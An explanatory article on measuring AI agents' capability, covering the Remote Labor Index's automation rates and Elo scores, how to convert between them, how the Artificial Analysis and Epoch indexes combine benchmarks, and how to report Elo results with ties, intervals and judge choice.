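Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs a team or contact with the client. They also left out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects and they would have provided little information. Leaving out content writing makes sense for a benchmark meant to distinguish between agents, but it lowers the success rate, so the rate isn't an estimate of the share of all remote work that AI can do.

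### How people judge the work

The success rate, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's. Three evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. Each evaluator reads the brief, compares the agent's work with the professional's, and decides whether the agent's is worse and unacceptable to a reasonable client, as good and acceptable, or better.

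Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was easy to reach because nearly all the deliverables were failures. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree 94.2% of the time. The researchers' other checks are more useful. They audited every success by hand, and two of them re-examined 50 random comparisons and found no wrongly rejected work. With a sample of 50, that result is still compatible with evaluators wrongly rejecting up to 5.8% of deliverables, more than twice the best automation rate at launch.

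For the Elo score, evaluators compare two agents' deliverables, with the professional's as a reference, and judge which is closer to being acceptable and which is of higher quality. Quality decides the match only if both deliverables are acceptable. At launch, almost no agent deliverables were acceptable, so nearly every match was decided by which one was closer to acceptable. As agents improve, quality will decide more matches, so what the Elo score measures will gradually change.

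These judgements are harder. Evaluators could choose either agent or a tie, and they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. They picked opposite agents in only 5.9% of cases, so most disagreements were about whether to call a tie.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted one Bradley–Terry model to both the matches between agents and the comparisons against professionals. They anchored the scale by setting the human baseline at 1,000. That baseline combines the work of many professionals, each on a project in their own field.

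### Launch results

The table gives the launch results for seven agents, including GPT-5 in two kinds of agent software. The number of completed projects can be calculated from the published rates, which are all multiples of 1/240.

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | 441 |
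| GPT-5 (command line) | 4 | 1.7% | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | 454 |
| GPT-5 (computer use) | 2 | 0.8% | 431 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 411 |

The automation rates hardly distinguish the agents. If Manus and Gemini were equally good and completed eight projects between them, a split at least as uneven as six to two would happen by chance about 29% of the time. This is a floor effect, in which a test too hard for everyone gives everyone nearly the same score. Mazeika and colleagues added the Elo score to measure progress on projects that no agent could finish. An agent that delivers a usable floor plan with two mistakes can beat one that delivers a corrupted file, though a client would reject both.

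Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same automation rate, but their Elo scores differ by 27 points. ChatGPT agent ranks third by Elo but fifth by automation rate, where it is behind Sonnet 4.5 and the command-line version of GPT-5.

That reversal could easily be luck. A typical pair of agents was compared on 25 projects, so each agent had roughly 150 matches against the other six. A rating based on 150 matches has a standard error of about 20 to 30 points, and ChatGPT agent leads Sonnet 4.5 by 13 points. Manus's 98-point lead over Gemini is probably real.

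Mazeika and colleagues also conclude from the Elo scores that newer models generally do better than older ones. The launch table supports this only loosely, because Manus, which produced most of its deliverables in June 2025, ranks first, ahead of GPT-5 from August and Sonnet 4.5 from September.

A $50 project also counts as much toward the automation rate as a $5,000 one. Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 completed the same number of projects, but Sonnet 4.5's were worth $1,280 and Grok 4's were worth $858. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the benchmark's total value of $143,991.

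### Converting a success rate into an Elo score

Mazeika and colleagues describe the automation rate as the agent's chance of a win or tie against the human baseline. If p is that chance and the human rating is 1,000, the expected-score formula can be solved for the agent's rating, R:

R = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

For Manus, p is 0.025, so the odds are 0.025 / 0.975, or 0.0256. The base-10 logarithm of the odds is −1.591, which puts Manus 636 points below the professionals, at 364. Claude Fable 5's rate of 15.8% converts to 709, and Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3% converts to 939.

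The conversion treats a tie as a full win, but the Bradley–Terry fit counts a tie as half a win for each side. An agent that tied with the professional on every project would have an automation rate of 100%, which converts to an infinite rating, although its Elo score should be 1,000. The converted scores are therefore upper limits. The lower limits assume that every success was a tie:

| Automation rate | Elo if every success is a win | Elo if every success is a tie |
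|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 364 | 241 |
| 15.8% | 709 | 573 |
| 41.3% | 939 | 766 |

The published rates don't separate wins from ties, so Fable 5.2 could be anywhere between 61 and 234 points below the professionals.

It also isn't clear what automation rate would count as matching a person. Suppose a second, equally skilled freelancer redid every project. Their wins and losses would balance, for an Elo score of 1,000. Their automation rate would be 50% if evaluators never called a tie, but it would probably be well above that, because evaluators call a tie whenever the work is acceptable and about as good as the first freelancer's. Nobody has measured this rate, because each project has only one human deliverable.

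### Why a low rate can rise suddenly

Equal steps in Elo produce very unequal steps in the automation rate. The table uses the same formula in reverse and ignores ties.

| Elo (human = 1,000) | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| 400 | 3.1% |
| 500 | 5.3% |
| 600 | 9.1% |
| 700 | 15.1% |
| 800 | 24.0% |
| 900 | 36.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% |

If a developer's agents gained 100 Elo points with every release, their success rate would rise by about two percentage points per release at first and by 14 at the end. Someone watching only the success rate might reasonably think that progress had been slow and then suddenly sped up.

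In June 2026, the best published success rate on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) was still 4.17%, for Claude Opus 4.6. 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports that Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher and co-author of the RLI paper, did not expect agents' abilities to improve quickly. By 12 July, Claude Fable 5 had a rate of about 16%.

Which improvement looks larger also depends on the scale. Going from 2.5% to 15.8% means completing 32 more projects, and going from 15.8% to 41.3% means completing 61 more. On the converted Elo scale, the first improvement is 345 points and the second is 230. The number of projects is more useful to a company deciding how much work to give an agent, while Elo points are more useful for tracking progress when nearly every agent fails.

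Converting the rate doesn't remove the floor effect. Near zero, the converted score depends heavily on luck. An agent that completes three projects instead of two gains 71 points, while one that completes 100 instead of 99 gains about three. An agent that completes none has no finite score. The RLI's Elo scores are useful near the floor because they include matches between agents, which add information that the rate doesn't contain.

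### Why the published Elo scores are higher

The published launch scores are much higher than the converted ones. Manus has 509 instead of 364, and Gemini has 411 instead of 170. Taken literally, a rating of 509 means Manus should match or beat the professional on 5.6% of projects, but it did so on 2.5%. Gemini's 411 corresponds to 3.3%, four times its actual rate.

Counting ties as half-wins can't explain this, because it would lower the agents' ratings. The matches between agents can partly explain the difference in spacing, such as Manus leading Gemini by 98 points in the published scores and by 194 in the converted ones. One rating has to fit both an agent's record against the professionals and its record against other agents. These records measure different things, since an agent may regularly come closer than its rivals to an acceptable result and still rarely reach one.

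But the comparisons between agents can't explain why all seven ratings are too high. A plain Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each competitor's total wins, so if its ratings overstate how often one agent matches the professionals, they must understate it for another. The published ratings overstate it for all seven, which no weighting of the comparisons could produce from the published rates.

The most likely cause is a penalty in the fit that pulls ratings closer together. Standard software for this kind of model often applies one by default. Mazeika and colleagues averaged the results for each pair of competitors before fitting. That left only 28 data points for seven agents and the human baseline, so even a small penalty could have a large effect. They don't mention a penalty, and other causes are possible. For example, the fit may have included successes that the audit later rejected.

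Whatever the cause, a list that mixes published and converted scores can be misleading. Opus 4.6 completed ten projects and Manus completed six, but Opus 4.6's rate converts to 455, which would place it below Manus's published 509.

### Results in 2026

Scale AI's public leaderboard for the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still describes the Elo method but ranks agents only by automation rate. Keeping Elo ratings up to date takes a lot of evaluators' time. At launch, evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge an agent against the professionals on one project, or about 137 hours for three evaluators and 240 projects. Comparing two agents took 17.4 minutes per evaluation. At that rate, adding an agent to a pool of 15 and comparing it with each of them on 25 projects would take over 200 hours, even with only two evaluators.

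The table gives later automation rates with their converted Elo scores, which are upper limits for the reason given above. The first four rates come from the Center for AI Safety and the rest from the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Automation rate | Converted Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 455 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 530 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 583 |
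| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 709 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 735 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 768 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 773 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 939 |

Anthropic announced the last of these models on 9 November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Its lead is too large to be luck, because the ranges of plausible true rates don't overlap. With 240 projects, a measured rate of 41.3% is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 48%, and a measured rate of 21.3% with one of about 16% to 27%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are only one project apart, so that difference could be luck.

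Some reports, including the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, give Fable 5 a rate of 16.1% instead of 15.8%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. A rate of 16.1% on those 218 projects means 35 successes. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later rate of 15.8% means 38 successes, which implies that Fable 5 succeeded on three of the 22.

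### Changes in agent software

The human deliverables have stayed the same since launch, but the agents' software and budgets have changed. In the launch tests, agents spent an average of $2.34 per project and never more than $30, and the computer-use agent had a default session limit of one hour. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's setup had a 24-hour limit, larger budgets, a second agent as critic, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a graphics processor for projects that needed one.

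Like the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, the increase from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects more than better models. The software may have mattered even at launch, when GPT-5 completed four projects from the command line and two using a graphical desktop. That difference is small enough to be luck, and GPT-5's two Elo scores were only five points apart.

The Center for AI Safety now runs each model in the strongest publicly available agent software for its family, with small changes. This is sensible for measuring what AI can do for a client today, but less suitable for measuring how much the models themselves have improved.

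Anthropic's figures have a similar problem because Fable 5.2 ran at its "high" effort setting, while the other models' scores come from their highest available settings. The table doesn't list a budget or the agent software, and it cites the model's system card for the method. Fixing the human score as an anchor doesn't correct for differences in the agents' working conditions.

### An automated judge with the right order and the wrong rates

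Human evaluation is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers tuned its threshold on four earlier models until its overall acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3%. They then tested it on two models they hadn't used for tuning.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
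|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated the rates by a factor of two to three, or about 205 converted Elo points for GPT-5.5 and 163 for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models well, with Spearman's rho of 0.90 against the human ranking. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge can track relative progress but can't replace people for measuring absolute capability.

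The researchers attribute the errors to the judge's poor skill with professional software. For instance, GPT-5.5's picture of a bathroom looks acceptable until someone opens the 3D model behind it. A threshold tuned on weak agents, whose mistakes are easy to see, may also fail on stronger ones. Once agents learn to produce work that looks finished, a judge that relies on appearance will accept more of it, even if the number of usable deliverables stays the same.

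## Capability indexes that merge Elo scores with percentages

The Remote Labor Index publishes its success rates and Elo scores separately. Evaluators who want one number to summarize many tests have to put percentages and Elo scores on the same scale. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, converts Elo scores into fractions and averages them with percentages. Epoch AI, a research institute, leaves Elo scores out of its index but converts percentages into a rating that works much like Elo.

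### GDPval and GDPval-AA

OpenAI released GDPval in 2025 to measure how well models do paid work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in nine major sectors of the US economy, and most ask for the documents, slides or spreadsheets that a professional would produce. Experts compare a model's deliverable with a professional's without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of tasks on which the model wins or ties. Like the automation rate, it is an absolute metric that uses a professional's work as the standard.

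GDPval-AA is an Elo version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis. It uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, but the matches are between models. In each match, one of three LLM judges picks the better of two models' submissions for the same task. Artificial Analysis first spreads the matches evenly, then mostly pairs models with similar ratings because close matches are more informative.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the scale so that human performance had a rating of 1,000, as in the Remote Labor Index. Claude Opus 4.8 was then rated 1,638, which implies an expected score of 97.5% against the professionals, but its success rate on the Remote Labor Index converts to a rating of at most 583. The two tests use different tasks and judges, so setting human performance at 1,000 on both doesn't make their scales comparable.

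The human reference point didn't last. Since September, Artificial Analysis has fixed the scale by holding one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600.

### From Elo points to index points

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in use since October 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests. The index included GDPval-AA from January to October. Its only Elo score now comes from AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks in four simulated business projects.

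Artificial Analysis uses LLM judges to mark each AA-Briefcase submission against a list of pass-or-fail checks, and to separately compare its analysis and its presentation with another model's. The company then turns the pass-or-fail results into artificial matches between models, so that it can fit an Elo score to them and combine all three results. Like any Elo score, the combined score doesn't show how much of the work a model did properly.

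The index then converts the Elo score back into a fraction:

converted score = (Elo − 500) / 2000.

Ratings below 500 count as 0 and ratings above 2500 count as 1. The result has a weight of 15%. The table applies this rule to ratings from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard in early December 2026, and to the anchor, GPT-5.5 at medium effort.

| Model | Elo | Converted score | Index points |
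|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1811 | 0.656 | 9.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1781 | 0.641 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Max) | 1653 | 0.577 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 1000 | 0.250 | 3.8 |

The rule sets an exchange rate between Elo points and correct answers. This is how much a model would have to improve on some of the tests to gain one index point:

| Test | Weight | Improvement worth one index point |
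|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (business projects) | 15% | 133 Elo points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 4.7 of 70 tasks |
| HLE-Diamond (expert-level questions) | 10% | 100 of 1,000 questions |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy (factual questions) | 10% | 300 of 3,000 questions |
| GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 5% | 100 of 500 attempts |

A 133-point Elo lead means an expected score of 68%, so in this index, going from an even record against another model to winning 68% of comparisons counts as much as answering 100 more HLE-Diamond questions correctly.

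The rate for converting Elo points to index points is a convention. If the scale ran from 500 to 1500, every Elo gap within that range would count twice as much, although the published weight would still be 15%. This choice can decide which model ranks first. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on the index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60, and their AA-Briefcase ratings were 1720 and 1574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026). AA-Briefcase wasn't in the index yet. At its present weight, that 146-point lead would be worth 1.1 index points, about as much as the gap between the two models' index scores.

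The AA-Briefcase ratings look very precise. Their confidence intervals are about ± 10 points for the leading models, compared with about ± 25 on GDPval-AA, which has more than twice as many tasks. The intervals are probably narrow because AA-Briefcase has many checks per task. But results on the same task are likely to be related, as in DiagnosticIQ, so the uncertainty about how a model would do on new projects may be much larger.

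### What a reset does

Artificial Analysis has changed its Elo scales several times in 2026. The table shows the same model's ratings before and after these changes, including current ratings from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* leaderboard.

| Model | Test | Earlier Elo | Later Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GDPval-AA | 1890 (May) | 1638 (June) |
| Claude Opus 5 | GDPval-AA | 1861 (July) | 1730 (late November) |
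| Claude Opus 5 | AA-Briefcase | 1720 (July) | 1653 (early December) |

On the November leaderboard, which rates both models together, Claude Opus 5.5 has a rating of 1866 and leads Opus 5 by 136 points, which gives it an expected score of 69% against Opus 5. Comparing its November rating with Opus 5's July rating of 1861 could make the newer model seem no better.

The gaps between models changed much less than the ratings. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Opus 4.8 above GPT-5.5 by 121 points. After the June reset, Opus 4.8's rating was 252 points lower, but it still led GPT-5.5 by 107. The gap probably shrank because the reset also brought in new judges and raised the limit on agent turns from 100 to 250.

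These changes also affect the index. Opus 4.8's index score fell from 61.4 in late May to 56 in mid-June, although the model was the same. GDPval-AA then had a weight of 20% and, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the same conversion rule that AA-Briefcase has now. Under that rule, a drop of 252 Elo points lowers the index score by 2.5 points, so the reset could explain nearly half of the fall. Artificial Analysis had also replaced two other tests with harder versions, dropped one that no longer separated the best models, and changed the weights.

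Index scores can also rise without any change in the models being evaluated. Opus 5 went from 61 in July to 63 in August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade the answers.

To keep scores steady between versions, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's Elo score when it adds the model to the index. The published leaderboard keeps changing, so an index score recomputed from it can differ from the official one, as Raschka points out. Freezing can also put equally good models on different scales. If the company raised its anchor from 1,000 to 1,100 without updating the frozen ratings, a model added after the change would score 0.75 index points higher than an equally good one added before it. Artificial Analysis can avoid this by updating the frozen ratings whenever it changes the scale, as it did once for GDPval-AA during version 4.0.

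One of the September changes deliberately altered the gaps between ratings: Artificial Analysis began fitting them with Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for judges who sometimes pick the wrong answer. Suppose a judge picks the better submission 90% of the time and a model wins 64% of its matches with a rival. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives the model a lead of 100 points. Crowd-BT estimates that the model was really better in 67.5% of the matches, because 0.9 × 67.5% + 0.1 × 32.5% is 64%, and gives it a lead of 127 points. The order of the models hardly changes, but the wider rating gaps produce larger differences in the index.

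Artificial Analysis says it updates the index often because old tests stop being useful. When it announced version 4.2 in September, it said that it had held back changes for stability but that models were improving too quickly to wait (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The update removed a science test that the best models had nearly mastered and doubled the share of the index based on private test material, which is harder for developers to train on.

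That is a good reason to change the tests, but changing them means the index can't show progress over several versions. The Substack writer datamager calls the resets deliberate choices rather than mistakes, and argues that the same data could support a continuous measure. datamager proposes keeping at least three tests that are too hard for the best models, letting no test count for more than 40% of the measurement, and replacing any test that models will probably master within six months. Epoch's index also tries to provide a continuous scale, by estimating how hard each test is.

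### What five percentage points are worth

An average of percentages gives the same credit for going from 50% to 55% as for going from 90% to 95%, while an Elo scale gives more credit for the second. The formula that converts a Remote Labor Index success rate to Elo also works when the opponents are tasks, such as Codeforces problems. The table applies this formula to a model that solves a given share of equally difficult tasks.

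| Success rate | Model's lead over the tasks |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 382 |
| 95% | 512 |
| 99% | 798 |

Going from 50% to 55% adds 35 points and removes a tenth of the model's errors, while going from 90% to 95% adds 130 points and halves its errors.

Percentages are the better guide to how much work a model will get done, but someone who has to find and correct the mistakes in 1,000 answers will care more that mistakes have fallen from 100 to 50.

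The conversion assumes that all the tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that half of them are rated 1200 and half 2000. A model rated 1600 solves 91% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones, or 50% overall. To reach 55%, it needs about 100 more Elo points, rather than the 35 it would need if all the tasks were equally hard, because a small improvement barely changes its success rate on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for it. Five percentage points can therefore represent quite different amounts of progress on two benchmarks, depending on how widely their tasks vary in difficulty.

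The Elo figures are also less certain near the top of the scale. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 11 Elo points for a score of 50% and about 25 for a score of 95%.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Item response theory was developed for exams, where examiners may need to compare students who answered different questions. It estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies it to models and whole benchmarks. The expected score of a model with ability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

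1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))).

If the model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope, a, determines how quickly the score rises with ability. On a benchmark with a steep slope, models go from failing to nearly perfect scores within a narrow range of ability, while a benchmark with a shallow slope, like the one with mixed difficulties above, can separate models over a much wider range.

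Epoch observes only the scores, so it estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. As with Elo ratings, adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also changes no prediction, so the scale needs two fixed points, whereas Elo needs one. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

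Here is an invented example in which the scores fit the formula exactly:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | not tested | 130 |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 10% | 150 |
| Model X | 90% | 25% | 160 |
| Model Y | not tested | 50% | 170 |

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are equally far from 50% on benchmark 1, so its difficulty is halfway between them, at 140. The slope that gives 25% at 130 and 75% at 150 is about 0.11.
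2. Model X's 90% on benchmark 1 then puts it at 160.
3. GPT-5 and model X, at 150 and 160, score 10% and 25% on benchmark 2. The only curve through both points has a difficulty of 170 and the same slope of 0.11.
4. Model Y scores 50% on benchmark 2, so its ability is 170 too.

Model Y and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have not been tested on the same benchmark, but the scale puts them 40 points apart and predicts that model Y would score 96% on benchmark 1. Real scores never fit perfectly, so Epoch fits them all at once to minimize the overall error. Performance on harder benchmarks counts for more, and Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores.

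Epoch describes the ECI scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Like Elo, it has no maximum. The number of Elo points per ECI point varies, though, because each benchmark has its own slope. In the example, one ECI point corresponds to about 19 Elo points on either benchmark, but it would correspond to half as many on a benchmark with half the slope.

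ECI covers several years on one scale, so it can be used to study trends. Epoch AI combined ECI scores with estimates of each model's training computation and concluded that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. An index whose tests and weights change every few months couldn't support such an estimate.

Epoch doesn't use Elo scores, such as those of WebDev Arena, because its formula requires benchmark scores between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis's conversion would produce such scores, but its limits of 500 and 2500 would be arbitrary, and the results would shift whenever the leaderboard changed its scale.

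### Criticisms of a single number

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests on the models it ranks, while Epoch often has only some of a model's scores. Developers choose which benchmarks to report and may leave out the ones where their model does badly. Epoch responds that it also runs its own evaluations and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad. It also scores a model only if it has results from at least four benchmarks.

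These rules help less when a developer has trained a model specifically to do well on a popular benchmark. In the example, if model X had been tested only on benchmark 1 and its developer had raised its score from 90% to 96%, its ECI would rise from 160 to 170. That increase is half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The effect would be smaller with four or more benchmarks. Epoch acknowledges this problem and says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more, which would make those models look closer to proprietary ones than they are.

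Averages hide differences between skills. In a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis index that Raschka describes, Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total but would be much better suited to laboratory work and much less suited to office work.

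Epoch says that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI even though it is very capable in its own field. Both organizations therefore publish scores for separate fields. A model might have an ECI of 160 for mathematics and 155 overall, meaning Epoch would expect its mathematics results from a model with a general score of 160. Epoch publishes a score for a field only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of the field's benchmarks, because scores close to 0% or 100% give little information about a model's exact ability.

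Because Epoch fits all the data together, a new model or benchmark can slightly change the scores of models that nobody has retested. Artificial Analysis freezes its Elo scores to avoid this, but its index jumps when the version changes. Epoch's approach seems better for following progress over the years, as long as readers take all the scores from the same date.

Epoch notes that you can't tell what a model can do from an ECI of 150 alone. It therefore publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an ECI value into an expected score. In the example, an ECI of 150 corresponds to 75% on benchmark 1 and 10% on benchmark 2. An Elo leaderboard doesn't offer this conversion because it estimates only the strength of the models, while the ECI fit also estimates the difficulty of the tests.

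The curves give only expected scores for a given ECI, so a model's actual scores may be higher or lower. An Artificial Analysis score of 60 can't be converted back into test results at all, since many combinations of results produce it. To know whether a model is good enough for a particular job, readers still have to look at its results on the individual tests.

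## How to report an Elo score and an absolute score together

An evaluator has to know what the reader is deciding before choosing a score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, makes this the first step in *Best Practice* (2026), its guide for outside evaluators. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also begins with objectives and the choice of benchmark in its draft guide to automated benchmarks, announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building a custom assessment from an organization's objectives.

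### Choosing the score for the decision

A team needs a relative score to choose among models, and an absolute score with a threshold to decide whether any of them is fit for use. The team should write down the threshold before seeing any results, because afterwards it would be tempting to set it just below the favourite's score. If both decisions matter, the team can drop the models that miss the threshold and then rank the rest.

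For a filter for harmful posts, separate thresholds on precision and recall are safer than a single threshold on F1, because filters with the same F1 can make very different mistakes. Which mistake matters more depends on how the tool is used. In the International Network's example of a hiring tool, one firm may want high recall so that it doesn't miss strong candidates, and another may want high precision to screen out unqualified ones.

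The threshold also has to allow for chance. If a site requires 80% recall and its test has 200 harmful posts, a filter needs to catch about 172 of them (86%) for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its recall to reach 80%.

### The minimum report for an Elo score

A reader can't interpret an Elo score without knowing how the evaluator produced it. The report should give at least:

- **Pool and dates:** which models, in which versions and settings, and when the comparisons took place.
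- **Comparisons:** the total, the number for each model, and who or what judged them.
- **Tie rule:** whether ties count as half-wins, drop out or have their own term in the model, and how many there were.
- **Fitting method:** Bradley–Terry or match-by-match Elo. For match-by-match Elo, the report also needs the K-factor, the starting rating and the number of reorderings.
- **Anchor:** which competitor has a fixed rating, and what it is.
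- **Intervals:** the uncertainty of each score, and what the evaluator resampled to estimate it. Questions that come in groups need resampling by group.
- **Tied ranks:** a shared rank, or a range of ranks, for models that the data can't separate.

Two models aren't necessarily tied when their intervals overlap, though readers often assume they are. Suppose two models have scores of 1506 ± 4 and 1500 ± 4. The intervals overlap, but if the errors are independent, the interval for the difference is only ± 5.7, so the six-point lead is slightly larger than the margin of error. Evaluators can calculate this interval by recording the gap between the two models each time they resample the data.

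### Match order and the fitting method

Boubdir and colleagues tested how much match order affects Elo ratings. They simulated 1,000 matches between two models, shuffled the results into as many as 10,000 different orders, and recalculated the ratings each time. When the better model won 60% of its matches, a single order was enough to rank the two correctly. When it won 51%, a single order often gave the wrong ranking, and a larger K-factor made this worse. In human votes on real models, the ratings were likewise stable for a pair that split the votes 64 to 36 and volatile for a pair that split them 51 to 49.

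Boubdir and colleagues found that Elo ratings stabilized when averaged over about 100 orderings of the matches, so they recommend at least that many. They also suggest a small K-factor for closely matched models and a larger one when there is a clear winner. This advice is hard to follow in a pool that contains both kinds of pair.

The order in which votes are processed can change Elo ratings substantially. In one simulation with K set to 16, the average over 100 orders had a standard error of about 3 points, so a rating from a single order was typically about 30 points from the average. For two equally good models with K set to 32, a rough calculation puts the standard deviation of the gap between their ratings at about 75 points. More votes don't reduce this, because each new result can still move the ratings just as far. Averaging over 100 orders cuts it to about 7.5 points, which is still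 large compared with many gaps on a leaderboard.

Daynauth and colleagues found that averaging over 100 vote orders was not enough to get a stable ranking. They then averaged over 10,000 orders, twice, with the same votes, and the ranking was still not stable. By the same rough calculation, the remaining fluctuation would be under one Elo point, so the instability probably affected only models that were almost exactly tied.

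Reordering the matches also doesn't add evidence. A model that would win 51% of all possible matches loses the majority of a 1,000-match sample about one time in four, and reordering that sample doesn't correct the result. The standard errors that Boubdir and colleagues report for their averages, some as small as 0.35 points, measure only the effect of order. With 1,000 matches between two models, the sampling error of the gap between their Elo scores is about 11 points.

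A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't depend on the order of the votes, but it isn't the best method by every measure. Daynauth and colleagues ran four methods on 244,978 Chatbot Arena votes for 57 models. One was Glicko, a relative of Elo that tracks how uncertain each rating is, as TrueSkill does. Another was a Markov chain, which ranks models by simulating walkers that move from model to model, usually towards the winner of a match.

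| Method | Trios of models ranked in the order the votes imply | F1 for predicting wins in unseen votes |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 0.82 |
| Match-by-match Elo | 68.2% | 0.90 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 0.77 |

The first column covers trios in which most voters preferred A to B and B to C. Daynauth and colleagues produced the second by fitting the ratings to three quarters of the votes and comparing predicted with actual wins in the remaining quarter. Elo predicted best, but they advise against it because its results change so much with the K-factor and the order of the matches. They recommend Glicko for large sets of votes in which some models have many more matches than others, and Bradley–Terry for most other data.

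The uneven number of matches per model seems to cause much of the difference. Models in the Arena data had between 954 and 30,416 matches each. On a smaller data set with nearly equal numbers of matches per model, all four methods had an F1 of 0.87 or 0.88. An evaluator who controls the pairings can therefore avoid much of the problem by spreading them evenly across models.

### How many votes a small lead needs

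A ten-point lead means an expected score of 51.44%, or 1.44 percentage points better than even. With n decisive votes, the standard error of the share of wins is about 0.5 / √n. The lead is distinguishable from zero at the usual 95% level when 1.96 standard errors are no larger than the lead:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.01439)² ≈ 4,600.

A sample of 4,600 votes is enough only if it shows at least the true lead. The measured lead will be too low about half the time, so an evaluator with that many votes has only an even chance of detecting a real ten-point difference. An 80% chance takes about twice as many votes.

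| True lead | Share of decisive votes won | Votes for an even chance of detecting it | Votes for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 25 points | 53.6% | 740 | 1,500 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 190 | 380 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 49 | 100 |

Halving the lead between two models roughly quadruples the number of head-to-head votes needed to detect it. If the evaluator compares the models only through others in the pool, each needs about 9,300 votes against opponents of similar strength for an even chance of detecting a ten-point lead. The total for both models is four times the number of votes needed in a direct comparison.

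Ties can also raise or lower the number of votes needed, depending on how the fit treats them. Suppose a quarter of votes are ties. If the ten-point lead comes from a fit that drops ties, the evaluator has to collect about 6,200 votes to get 4,600 decisive ones. If the fit counts ties as half-wins, about 3,500 votes are enough, because a ten-point lead then means a larger advantage in the decisive votes.

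### Elo scores from LLM judges

LLM judges make it easy to collect thousands of comparisons, but more comparisons reduce only the sampling error. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5's win rate against a fixed opponent on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 79.0% ± 2 with one judge and 49.1% ± 2.5 with another, which moved the model from second place to eighth. On the Elo scale, these win rates correspond to a lead of 230 points and a deficit of 6. Neither interval covers the effect of changing the judge, so a report should name the judge and its version.

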